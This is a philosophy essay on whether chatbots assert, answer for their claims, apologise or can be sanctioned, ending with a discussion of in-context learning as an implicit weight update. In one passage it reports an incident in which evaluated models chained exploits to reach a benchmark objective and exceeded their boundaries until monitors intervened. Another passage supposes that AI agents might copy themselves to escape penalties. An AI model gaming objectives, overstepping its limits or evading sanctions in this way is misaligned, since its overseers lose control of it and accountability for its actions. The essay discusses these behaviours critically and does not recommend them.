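Other sceptics focus on how models learn. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses Brandom's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. Children learn to speak among people who hold them answerable for what they say by treating it as right or wrong. Models, he argues, learn which words tend to follow which. Preference training adds correction, but in his view models still only conform to patterns and do not respond to norms as norms.

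The description fits pretraining better than preference training. In ordinary texts, "Sydney" may well follow "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. When a rater judges the answer by whether it is true, the resulting penalty makes "Sydney" less likely despite that pattern. The norm behind the penalty therefore concerns truth rather than which words occur together, although it reaches the weights only as a number. Sambrotta's claim that the model doesn't receive the norm as a norm is better supported.

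The fact that language models work statistically is also not enough to exclude them. Brandom locates norms in how people treat one another, and does not require a speaker's brain to contain anything other than regular processes. To exclude the models, Sambrotta needs to show that they cannot respond to an objection as a reason.

Sambrotta calls chatbots' outputs "degenerate speech acts". The term builds on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying the right words performs an act only under the right conditions. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name, he hasn't named the ship. Similarly, Sambrotta thinks, a chatbot's "The capital is Sydney" has the form of an assertion, but there is no agent to take on the commitment. This classification explains why chatbots' outputs so closely resemble assertions, but it gives no further reason to think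 that they aren't assertions, since it assumes that no suitable agent exists.

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) illustrates what taking part would involve by imagining a woman who glimpses his oversized tabby cat, Tibby, and says "There is a tiger." She commits herself to there being a tiger, and so to there being a mammal and a living thing. A listener can correct her on the facts or dispute how she uses the word. If she mistakes a leopard for a tiger, someone can tell her that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots.

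A system that captions photographs may produce "There is a tiger" at the right moments. Schlangen says that such a system conforms to a norm, but participation requires treating the norm as a reason, which speakers can offer, request and challenge. Greater accuracy would not remove this difference, because accuracy presupposes a settled set of right answers, and often there is none. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. A system that always matched one set of labels would not be taking part in a dispute over which labels to use.

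Schlangen had GPT-3 in mind when he wrote. He asked it which of two objects held up to the screen was green, and it repeated its earlier description of the colour. Many models now take images as well as text, and chatbots routinely defend their answers by citing a standard, such as that a capital is the seat of government, not the largest city. Schlangen accepted that a system would come closer to meaningful language use if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections. This part of his scepticism can therefore weaken as models improve.

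The rest of it is harder to weaken. He holds that a system cannot take on commitments because it cannot "suffer the consequences", so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for them. Whether this is right depends largely on what counts as a consequence. Nora's instance lost its entitlement to "Sydney", and in Brandom's theory a loss of standing is already a sanction. But the villager who loses his right to attend the festival presumably wanted to go. A sceptic can fairly doubt that a change of standing is a sanction if it makes no difference to whoever undergoes it, and Fenoglio likewise says that a model has no stake in the exchange. Requiring such a difference adds a condition to Brandom's account of internal sanctions, though not an unreasonable one.

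### Young children and future institutions

The three conditions in *Asymmetric Communication* also fit an eighteen-month-old child fairly well. She points at a dolphin and says "fish". The adults decide whether she is right, her parents are responsible for any trouble she causes, and if nobody hears her, the word has no effect. If the conditions exclude chatbots from discursive practice, they seem to exclude her too.

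A sceptic may accept the result for a child that young, and Sellars's remark that adults at first treat her noises as words by courtesy supports him. The result is much less acceptable for a four-year-old, who contradicts her parents, gives reasons and catches them out when they break a promise, although they still pay for the window she breaks. Speakers can therefore make claims of their own while others bear most of the practical consequences. This weakens any argument that a chatbot's mistakes are not its own because people bear the consequences of them.

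The sceptic might distinguish the younger child by what she will become. Adults correct her because they expect her to join them. Schlangen cites a study of infants aged 12 to 18 months in which about half their attempts to communicate led to repair, meaning efforts to sort out a failed or faulty message. But if adults can grant standing to a child in advance, they could in principle grant it to a machine, even if that would be unwise.

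A better way to distinguish the child from the chatbot is that the child who made the mistake also keeps the correction. This is plausible, but it brings back the argument from the split. Fenoglio's conditions were supposed to hold regardless of how anyone builds the system. If he needs the split to count the child as a participant and exclude the chatbot, part of his case again depends on current engineering.

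He leaves open whether new institutions might give artificial systems a position in the practice, and denies only that a machine could cross the line "from its own side". Suppose a regulator licensed medical chatbots. Each would have a public record of its advice, and doctors could challenge any entry in it. A tribunal could withdraw a chatbot's right to advise on a subject, and pharmacists would then stop acting on its advice about that subject. The chatbot could also question a doctor's prescription, and the doctor would have to reply.

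Such a chatbot would face challenges, risk losing its entitlements and assess others, so it would come close to meeting the criterion as Fenoglio states it. People would run the tribunal, but they also run the courts that hold companies to their contracts. The regulator would still have to decide what the licence covered. If it licensed a set of weights, a ruling about one conversation could stop every other conversation with that model. If it licensed individual threads, a patient could escape a ruling by starting a new thread. The institution would therefore have to decide which part of the system was to have standing before it could grant it.

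### Proto-assertion

The comparison with children also suggests a position between scepticism and full participation. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne have proposed that chatbots make proto-assertions. Sambrotta describes their proposal as treating the capacity to assert as a matter of degree, with language models in the middle, alongside people in the early stages of learning a language. An intermediate category has some appeal because, as Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?*, theories designed for human speakers often fit artificial ones badly. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale has described language models as "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it", a remark Belshaw used as the title of a blog post.

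Sambrotta rejects proto-assertion because a beginner partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model, he thinks, responds to norms of a different kind. Someone who has learned half the rules of chess is on the way to playing it, but someone who has learned to arrange the pieces in attractive patterns is not, however good the patterns are. The objection depends on his claim that models respond only to which words occur together, and preference training already makes that claim doubtful.

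The comparison with beginners is also weak because a chatbot is ahead of a toddler in one respect and behind her in another, so it is not at an earlier stage of the same development. A chatbot can explain why a dolphin is not a fish, which a toddler can't do. But if the toddler's father corrects her today, she may get it right next week, while a chatbot loses any correction it received when a new conversation starts. The term "proto-assertion" is more useful if it means having some of an asserter's abilities without others.

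Even a partial assertion would need an asserter, so a defender of proto-assertion still has to say whether that is the instance, the thread or the weights. The intermediate category lowers the standard for participation but does not settle which candidate meets it.

### Mastery of inference

Ryan Simonelli works in the same tradition as the sceptics but reaches a more favourable conclusion about what models can learn. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness animals have, from sapience, the ability to grasp concepts and so take part in giving and asking for reasons. In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), Simonelli disputes many philosophers' assumption that sapience requires sentience. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, he holds that to possess a concept is to have mastered the inferential role of an expression, and that training on linguistic data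 is in principle enough for this.

Whether anyone could learn "red" from text alone depends on which rules fix a word's meaning. Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, distinguishes two kinds of theory. A strong inferentialist includes rules that connect sentences with perception and action, such as the rule that one ought to say "That is red" on seeing a ripe tomato. A hyper-inferentialist admits only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. For example, "It is scarlet" implies "It is red", and "It is red all over" rules out "It is green all over". If rules of this second kind suffice, a text-only model has, in principle, everything it needs to learn the word, because text contains the uses of sentences that follow these rules.

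Critics dispute that mastering a word's inferential role is enough to mean something by it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that outputs have no meaning without the right intentions, and rejects the reply that relations among concepts could give them meaning. Sambrotta, who cites Simonelli's work, would say that a model can reproduce inferences without treating any of them as correct. The second objection is more serious for an inferentialist, since inferential roles in Brandom's theory are made of norms. But a human speaker shows her mastery in much the same way, by drawing the right conclusions and rejecting the wrong ones, so the sceptic has to explain what else she does that a model doesn't.

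Simonelli argues that a trained model can, at least in principle, have concepts. Training produces this mastery of concepts, so it belongs most naturally to the weights, and the instance exercises it. This fits the idea that weights and instance work together as a person's education and present speech do. But mastery of concepts doesn't yet give Nora's chatbot any commitments. Someone who has mastered chess from books but never played an opponent hasn't won a game, lost one or broken a rule. If Simonelli is right, the sceptic can't object that the chatbot doesn't grasp what "capital" means, but can still ask who was committed to the claim that Sydney is the capital.

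### Who speaks instead

If no part of the system made the claim, perhaps the company did. When a railway plays a recorded announcement that the train to Leeds is late, the railway is telling passengers so through a machine. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and the idea fits a bank's chatbot that gives the bank's opening hours. Sambrotta objects that a proxy must speak for a definite principal, and that ordinary exchanges with language models rarely have one.

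Nobody at the company behind Nora's and Sam's chatbot had considered whether Sydney was the capital, and its staff would have denied it if asked. If the company asserted everything its model produced, it would have been withdrawing the claim to Nora while defending it to Sam. The same contradiction arose for the weights. Unlike the weights, a company can issue a statement saying which answer it stands by, but it can't do so for millions of conversations that nobody there has read. The company that developed the model may also be different from the one that built a travel service on it, and neither need have authorised the other to speak for it.

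Schlangen makes a different and more defensible claim, that organisations must take responsibility for what their systems produce. This responsibility does not make the organisation the speaker, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite that the dog inflicted. The company can owe Sam the price of his ticket even if the company itself never told him anything.

Sometimes the user is the speaker. If Sam repeats "The capital is Sydney" to his sister, he has made the claim, and she can ask him for his grounds. He can say where he read it. But on the sceptic's view he cannot defer to the chatbot as Tom defers to the teacher who told him, because the chatbot has no entitlement to pass on.

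Another proposal treats the speaker as a fictional character. Sambrotta, who is sympathetic to this proposal, says that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the text on the screen prompts them to imagine an agent asserting things. The make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that its purpose is to learn about something real. A traveller who hears that a town lies on the heel of the Italian boot imagines a boot to find the town on a map. Nora might imagine a knowledgeable guide to find out about Australia.

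Fictionalism explains why people so readily say "you" to a chatbot they believe to be a mere program. It explains mistakes less well. A detective in a novel who names the wrong city misinforms nobody, but Sam flew to the wrong city because the chatbot named it. Nora was not pretending when she objected, since she gave real evidence about a real parliament and the next answer changed because of it. Many users are also not aware of imagining anything. The fictionalist can say that they are pretending without realising it, but it is simpler to say that some of them believe, rightly or wrongly, that something is talking to them.

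The last possibility is that no part of the system speaks. The answer "Sydney" would then be like a wrong instrument reading, and a right answer would still be useful. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* accepts that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from meaningless outputs. But a reader who disputes an answer has nobody to dispute it with. Schlangen contrasts chatbots with search engines, which send the user to a page whose publisher has a reputation to lose. If Sam had found "Sydney" on a travel writer's website, he could have written to her. A chatbot that answers in its own words removes the link to a publisher and provides no substitute.

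Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a mistake or harm for which nobody seems properly answerable. Fenoglio denies that language models create such a gap, because the people who design, authorise, deploy and tolerate them always remain accountable. He discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. Models under evaluation pursued a narrow benchmark objective by chaining unforeseen exploits, and they went beyond their intended boundaries before human monitors intervened. People had set the objective, permissions and boundaries, and people answered for the breach. Fenoglio accepts that machines can outrun supervision, but he blames their designers for failing to contain them.

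That is a good answer about who should pay, apologise and repair the system, although it leaves open how designers, deployers and users should divide the responsibility. It helps Sam less if he wants to know why anyone thought Sydney was the capital. The company's engineers could tell him how the model came to produce the word, but none of them held the view, so none could give him a reason for it or take it back as their own mistake.

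## Whether a sanction must leave a lasting change

The argument from the split depends on the premise that a thing answers for its claims only if sanctions can change it lastingly. Several philosophers deny that chatbots fully assert or apologise for reasons that seem similar, but most of them require something else, such as interests, a sense of being bound by one's claims, or a change of heart.

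### What Butlin and Viebahn require

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its outputs function only as probable continuations of a text. Further training may supply the descriptive function, so the case against chatbots depends mainly on sanctions. Butlin and Viebahn hold that sanctions are needed because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

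Butlin and Viebahn's main objection is that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, rather than that the raters who affect the weights are not the users who hear the claims. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and preference training may make a chatbot sensitive to such judgements, since human assessments shape how it answers. But chatbots fail the third condition. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Butlin and Viebahn on Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. People may mark down these systems' outputs and feed the marks back to them, but nothing can be good or bad for a system that has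 no interests.

Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people can press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself, and from then on it gives everyone better readings. The presses have changed it lastingly, but it still seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it, so lasting change is not enough for a sanction.

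The third condition doesn't require lasting change either. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some property of itself or its surroundings. A conscious being that existed for only one afternoon could care whether its listeners believed it, and losing their trust could be bad for it at the moment it happened.

The same reasoning applies to criticism in conversation. When Nora objects to "Sydney", the instance's next answer changes, so it is arguably sensitive to her judgement. But if nothing is bad for the instance, her objection is not a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, and storing it permanently would not make it one. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI, describes AI systems as having no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions. This treats whether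 a system can be punished and whether it can learn as one issue, but the thermometer improves in response to a button that cannot punish it.

Young children pose a difficulty for the third condition. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for a toddler in any robust sense, yet toddlers can learn when a carer says, "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". Butlin and Viebahn could reply that toddlers have many interests and that being disbelieved can harm them, as when a child says that her stomach hurts. This seems right, and it marks a difference between a toddler and a chatbot, even if neither worries about its reputation.

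Williams and Bayne also question how much the thermometer example shows, because a thermometer cannot defend its readings, switch from informing people to joking with them, or understand what its numbers mean. If it could, they think, people would be less sure that it came nowhere near making assertions. They may be right, but a thermometer that could defend its readings would in effect be a chatbot with a sensor, so anyone unsure whether chatbots make assertions would be equally unsure about it.

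Löhr's argument gives a separate reason to doubt that a training penalty is the right kind of sanction. He holds that a speaker's obligations are directed, meaning that the speaker owes them to particular people. If Jill tells Tom that the bank opens on Sundays, she owes it to him to be right, and normally he is the one who may complain if she is wrong. When raters mark down "Sydney", they are comparing candidate answers, and nobody has misled them about Australia. Nora asked a question and received a false answer, so if there is a speaker, it owed her the truth. In this respect her objection is a better candidate for a sanction than the penalty, although it produces much less lasting change.

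### Leighton's reset argument

Leighton argues most directly from the fact that corrections do not last. A user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the chatbot agrees and apologises. If the user asks again in a new conversation, the chatbot may repeat the mistake. Leighton concludes that "no genuine revision occurred" and that the user's correction only recalibrated the model's probabilities within one conversation.

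Leighton uses the example to distinguish norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system has learned patterns of behaviour that conform to norms, and it adjusts when someone points out a breach. He thinks chatbots are norm-sensitive. In another of his examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the chatbot mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the chatbot apologises and tells him about the town's replica of the tower.

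A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it. It treats its claims as its own commitments. When someone corrects it, it understands that it was committed to something the evidence rules out. It can give reasons and knows what part they play in an argument, and others can blame it or trust it. Leighton holds that norm-responsibility differs in kind from norm-sensitivity, and that responsibility for a chatbot's outputs lies with its developers, deployers and users.

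The reset shows that the weights have not changed, which nobody disputes. Whether it also shows that nobody revised anything depends on who was speaking. If the speaker was the model as a whole, it gave up "Sydney" and then asserted it again as if it had never been corrected. If the speaker was the thread, the second conversation has a new speaker, to which the objection was never made. Similarly, if Jill persuades Tom that the capital is Canberra and his cousin then tells her that it is Sydney, she doesn't conclude that Tom never changed his mind. So the reset argument counts against the thread only if one has already decided that the thread is not the participant.

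Leighton's remarks on memory suggest that he, too, cares less about the reset than about whether a chatbot treats its earlier claims as binding. Some chatbots can look up what they said in earlier sessions, but he argues that retrieving a claim is different from owning it. A chatbot may repeat an old claim or reject it, depending on which continuation the context makes likely, and nothing requires it to reconcile the two. He says much the same about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Given a dilemma, a model may reason its way to one action and, after a reset, to the opposite one. A chatbot that kept every correction it received would therefore still lack norm-responsibility unless it treated its earlier claims as binding.

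On this reading, repeating a mistake after a reset is at most an unreliable sign of lacking norm-responsibility. A speaker who took her claims seriously but forgot them overnight would also repeat her mistakes, while the recalibrated thermometer would stop giving wrong readings even though it has no norm-responsibility. Behavior within a single conversation would be better evidence, because the speaker still has access to both the claim and the objection.

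Leighton also requires more self-awareness than Brandom's scoring rules do. Jill counts Tom as committed to the claim that parliament sits in Sydney, even if he has never thought about it, because it follows from what he said. Leighton can fairly answer that Tom would recognise the commitment if Jill pointed it out. But this answer again concerns what a speaker does when challenged, and a reset removes the challenge.

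### Apologies and promises to do better

Chatbots often apologise when a user corrects them. Unlike a claim about Australia, an apology usually concerns what the speaker will do in future. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise. They begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, the categorical apology, which has twelve features. For example, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to accept it, and commits herself to reform, which means resisting opportunities to do the same thing again for the rest of her life. Magnus and colleagues class chatbots' apologies as rote apologies, which are at the other extreme and include the recorded message that a bank plays to callers on hold.

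In one of their examples, from October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining about an answer it had given "the other day". The answer had been wrong, and the user had lost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it, then asked what the topic had been so that it could give the correct information this time. It was apologising for an answer it knew nothing about. If the speaker is a thread, this one had not made the mistake, and it was like a new bank clerk apologising for what a colleague told a customer last week.

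Whether an apology requires a lasting change depends on what it promises. Löhr imagines a household assistant called Alexa 2.0, which gives a user who is back in Amsterdam the start time of a film in Hong Kong, then promises to be more careful about the time in the future. When the user has five friends coming and asks for a lasagne recipe, it finds one for two people, then promises to find a better one if the user will give it a second. Löhr's assistant learns from its user, so it could perhaps keep both promises. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory between conversations could keep only the promise about the recipe, and the user could complain within the minute if it didn't.

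If Löhr is right that a speaker owes a promise to the person who received it, then releasing a model next year that handles time zones better in general is at best a coincidental way for the company to keep the other promise. Magnus and colleagues also require more than lasting change. They say that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this would not indicate "a change of heart or decision" that the apology had expressed. The improvement would have to come from the resolve that the speaker expressed in apologising. They doubt that chatbots have the beliefs and intentions needed for such a resolve, or the first-person attitudes that an apology requires.

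Smith does not regard his twelve features as necessary for a genuine apology, so a chatbot's inability to reform does not by itself show that it cannot apologise. But a thread that apologises in the usual words promises more than it can deliver. Magnus and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, and might decline to apologise when its answer was right. A chatbot could already keep a promise to use Amsterdam time for the rest of the conversation.

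Retracting a claim commits a speaker to less than apologizing does. If the instance tells Nora that it was wrong and that the capital is Canberra, it has taken back the claim and has nothing left to do next week. Apologies therefore give us a reason to require persistence for promises about later conversations, but not for factual claims like the one about Australia's capital.

### Losing an entitlement and losing credibility

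Someone who accepts Brandom's account of internal sanctions, which consist only in a change of standing, can reject the demand for lasting change. On that account, the instance loses its entitlement to "Sydney" once Nora stops accepting the claim and anything that rests on it, whatever the instance is later disposed to do. Similarly, when a referee sends off a footballer in the last minute of the last match of her career, the sanction is complete even though it will never make her tackle more carefully.

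A sanction of this kind works only if some of the game is left. If the referee shows the red card after the final whistle, the footballer loses no right to play in that match, and a ban from the next one has no effect on a retired player. Similarly, loss of entitlement works as a sanction only while the conversation continues. If Nora types her objection and closes the window without sending it, she has removed a star from her own list, but nothing on the machine's side will make another move that the loss could affect. If she sends it and goes on to ask where she should fly, the loss matters at once, because she will reject any advice that depends on "Sydney".

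Credibility is different from entitlement to a single claim, as the boy who cried wolf discovered. Butlin and Viebahn's conditions concern credibility, and in Nora's case it does not belong to the thread. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her chatbot is a good one, which gets 5 per cent of geography questions wrong, and that it is a poor one, which gets 25 per cent wrong. Before she finds the mistake, she expects 85 per cent of its answers to be right. Once she has caught it in an error, the probability that it is a poor one is

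0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 0.83

and she now expects only about 78 per cent of its answers to be right.

She would be sensible to use the lower figure in her next conversation with the same model, because its error rate depends largely on its weights. Her discovery has then changed two entries, since the thread has lost its entitlement to "Sydney" and the model has lost some credibility. The next thread will start with a worse reputation because of a mistake it didn't make, and this won't affect the thread that made the mistake, because that thread will have ended.

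This is a serious objection to the view that loss of entitlement is enough. Loss of credibility is a large part of the penalty people face for careless speech, and here the penalty falls on something that cannot reply. But speakers who share a reputation can still make their own claims. A new employee of a firm known for missing deadlines has to overcome that reputation with every customer, but her promises are still her own. She can also build her own reputation over the years, whereas a thread has only one conversation in which to do so.

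Persistence matters more when the purpose of a sanction is to prevent harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, might escape a penalty by copying itself and acquiring new credentials. It compares this to company owners starting a new company to avoid the old one's liabilities. One remedy it discusses is to let the agent itself be a defendant, as the law allows a ship to be, so that there is always something to sanction. It also suggests requiring agents to hold bank accounts that deactivate when the money runs out.

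*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more doubtful about penalties after the event. Sanctions on people work through their bodies, assets and feelings, and an AI agent has none of these in the usual sense. The paper therefore finds no demonstrated effect of such a penalty on the agent's next act. The person liable for the agent also cannot pass the penalty on to it as fast as it works. An objection in conversation can affect the model's next answer, because its words are in the context when the model produces that answer. But its effect ends with the conversation, so it would do little to deter an agent that could start another.

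Kun's (2025) definition of accountability in *Can AI be Accountable?* also separates deterring harm from answering for a claim. On this definition, an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it about its actions, discuss them with it and sanction it. Kun thinks people too often cannot do any of these with present AI. A user who asks a chatbot why it said "Sydney" is at least attempting the first two, and neither requires the chatbot to still exist the next day.

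### Speakers with severe amnesia

People with severe anterograde amnesia have great difficulty forming new memories of events, though they may remember much of their lives before the amnesia began. They are a useful test because, unlike the thermometer, they have interests and retain few corrections.

Suppose Edith, who has such amnesia, tells her husband that the capital of Australia is Sydney. He objects that parliament meets in Canberra, and she admits she was wrong. An hour later she says "Sydney" again. By the reset test, she never revised her claim. Her husband would more naturally say that she changed her mind and then forgot. She made a claim, understood the objection and accepted it, and forgetting the exchange does not undo any of that. If this is right, a speaker can answer for a claim without undergoing lasting change.

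Real patients retain more than Edith does in this example. In 2006 Duff and colleagues studied four people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a later review, describes the design. Each patient worked with a familiar partner, such as a spouse or friend. Each person had a board with 12 numbered spaces and a set of 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract black and white figures with no established names. A low barrier hid each person's cards from the other but left their faces and gestures visible. The patient told the partner where to put each card, until the two boards matched.

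Psychologists use this task to study common ground, the information that speakers share and take for granted. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* explains that partners need many words in the first trial because they must agree on what to call each figure. In later trials the same figures appear in a different order, and the partners can rely on what they have already agreed. The patients in the 2006 study developed their own labels for the figures, and these labels became shorter and simpler from trial to trial. The time and number of words they needed per trial fell at a rate that did not differ from that of healthy participants.

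The result shows that people with severe amnesia can help build a shared vocabulary, which is a small part of linguistic practice. It also weakens the comparison with a language model, because the patients learned from earlier exchanges, so conversation did change them lastingly. A sceptic can say that Edith counts as a participant partly because real people with her condition still learn in this way. It is also hard to tell how much the patients and their partners each contributed to the improvement, since there were only four patients, and their partners knew them well and could remember the earlier trials.

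A later experiment, *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia*, compared how patients with amnesia and healthy people demonstrated tasks to adults and to children. The patients adapted their gestures to the listener but not their speech. Adjusting to another person in conversation therefore seems to depend on several abilities, and amnesia can damage some and spare others.

These experiments measured words, time and gestures, so they provide little evidence about whether other people hold patients to their promises. Everyday judgement suggests they would, in part. If Edith borrowed her sister's book and forgot to return it, her sister would probably not resent this, but would still expect the book back and remind her. Edith could make her promises more dependable by writing them down, as the amnesic hero of the film *Memento* does. Underwood, in *The marionette theater of AI*, compares him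 to AI agents that keep notes between conversations and, like him, sometimes forget to write them.

A language model with fixed weights has almost the opposite pattern of memory. Twenty minutes after saying "Sydney", Edith may sincerely deny having said it. An instance still has the words in its context, so it is better placed than she is to answer for what it said earlier in the same conversation. It is worse off than she is between conversations. If a model played the tangram game, it could reuse the agreed names while they remained in its context, but in a new conversation without the transcript it would have to agree on them again.

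It is also unclear which part of a language model corresponds to Edith. She was there for both conversations with her husband, and only a model's weights are present in two separate conversations. But a model, unlike Edith, can have two conversations at once, defending "Sydney" to Sam while withdrawing it to Nora. The instance is also a poor match, because it doesn't forget the correction as Edith does but keeps it until it stops running. Its nearest human counterpart would be someone who came into existence with an adult's education, talked for an afternoon and died. We can learn little about such a person from Edith's case, because her husband knew her before her illness and expects to talk to her again tomorrow.

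Edith also has something at stake during the conversation. She may be embarrassed to be wrong about Australia, and her embarrassment is real even though she will not remember it. She can therefore meet Butlin and Viebahn's third condition even though she retains almost nothing of the correction. Giving a permanent memory to an instance with no interests would make it more like the thermometer than like Edith.

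## Whether a change in context differs in kind from a change in the weights

The argument from the split depends on a sharp distinction between changing a model's weights and changing its context. A mathematical result from 2025 seems to blur that distinction. For any piece of context, it gives an exact formula for a change in the weights that would have had the same effect on the model's output at a given token. The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that Nora's objection amounted to a small edit of the weights, which would mean that users affect the part of the system that keeps the results of sanctions.

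### Context as a temporary weight change

A language model is a stack of blocks, and in each block a small network processes the output of attention at each token. The first layer of this network multiplies a vector by a grid of weights, W. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) compares what this layer produces with and without a piece of context.

Let a be the output of attention without the context and b its output with the context. The layer turns these into Wa and Wb. To get Wb from a alone, one can add this grid of numbers to W:

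D = W(b − a)aᵀ ÷ |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. When D multiplies a, the product aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. That leaves W(b − a), which equals Wb − Wa.

For example, let W be diag(1, 2), which keeps the first entry of a vector and doubles the second. Suppose the layer's input is a = (1, 0) without the context and b = (1, 1) with it. Then W(b − a) = W(0, 1) = (0, 2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and dividing by |a|² = 1 gives the weight change D, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the lower left corner. With the context, the layer produces Wb = (1, 2). Without the context but with the altered weights, it produces (W + D)a = (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2). The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer.

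Of all the grids that would work, D has the smallest sum of squared entries. Most real blocks also add their input to their output, and for these a second set of numbers, called biases, also changes in the full theorem. Dherin and colleagues checked the theorem on a ten-layer model trained to solve regression problems, and the outputs of its blocks agreed to within about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) generalises the formula further, and the change to W is still the product of one column and one row.

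### What the formula does not show

D depends on a and b, which differ from token to token. Suppose that at two more tokens attention produces (1, 1) with the context, but would have produced (0, 1) and then (1, 1) without it. The layer should then produce (1, 2) at all three tokens. The table shows the results of keeping the D from the first token and of using the single fixed change that minimizes the total squared error over the three.

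| Attention output without the context | Correct result | Result with the first D | Result with the best fixed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (1.33, 2.67) |

The first D works only for its own token, and the single D that best fits all three tokens is wrong for each of them. Dherin and colleagues accordingly suggest that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly. Training, by contrast, produces one set of weights that the model uses for every token until the next update.

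The computer also never calculates D when it answers a user. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the ordinary computation has the same output as another one that nobody runs. If Nora deletes her objection, there is no longer a b to compare with a, and W has not changed.

The formula also holds for any W and any change of input, provided a is not zero, so it applies even to a model with random weights reading nonsense. The formula therefore cannot show that a model has learned anything from its context, let alone that it has withdrawn a claim. Adding a £4 dessert to a £20 meal raises the bill as much as a 20 per cent price increase would, but the restaurant's prices stay the same for the next diner.

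### In-context learning as gradient descent

Earlier researchers had made the stronger claim that a context acts like the kind of weight change that training makes. Training mostly uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argued that attention can carry out such steps on examples in the context.

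The claim is easiest to see in regression. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict the partner of 3. A simple learner predicts w × x and starts with w = 0. If its error is half the sum of the squared differences, the slope of the error at the start is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 moves w to 2, and the learner predicts 6. A simplified attention layer, without the softmax, can get there directly. It takes each x as a key, each y as a value and 3 as the query, and computes

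0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6

No weight has changed, yet the prediction is what one step of gradient descent would have given. The 2022 paper also reported strong evidence that small transformers trained on tasks like this learned this construction by themselves. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a later proof that one layer of simplified attention, given normally distributed data, can do no better than a single step of gradient descent.

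Large language models may not do anything similar. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments trained models on the same kind of task they were later tested on, whereas language models develop in-context learning from training on ordinary text. The weights that theorists had constructed by hand were also unrealistic. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMa-7B, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

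Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. It makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages over the examples. But when the researchers gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its predictions varied with the order. Some versions of gradient descent take examples one at a time and also depend on their order, so this test alone doesn't rule out an equivalence between in-context learning and those versions. However, in-context learning and gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence of the two was still an open hypothesis.

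Other results made the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent look weaker. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models scored at least as well as trained ones on the similarity measures researchers had used, which suggests that the measures were not detecting learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that even on regression, transformers use a method that is faster than gradient descent and also takes account of how the slope changes.

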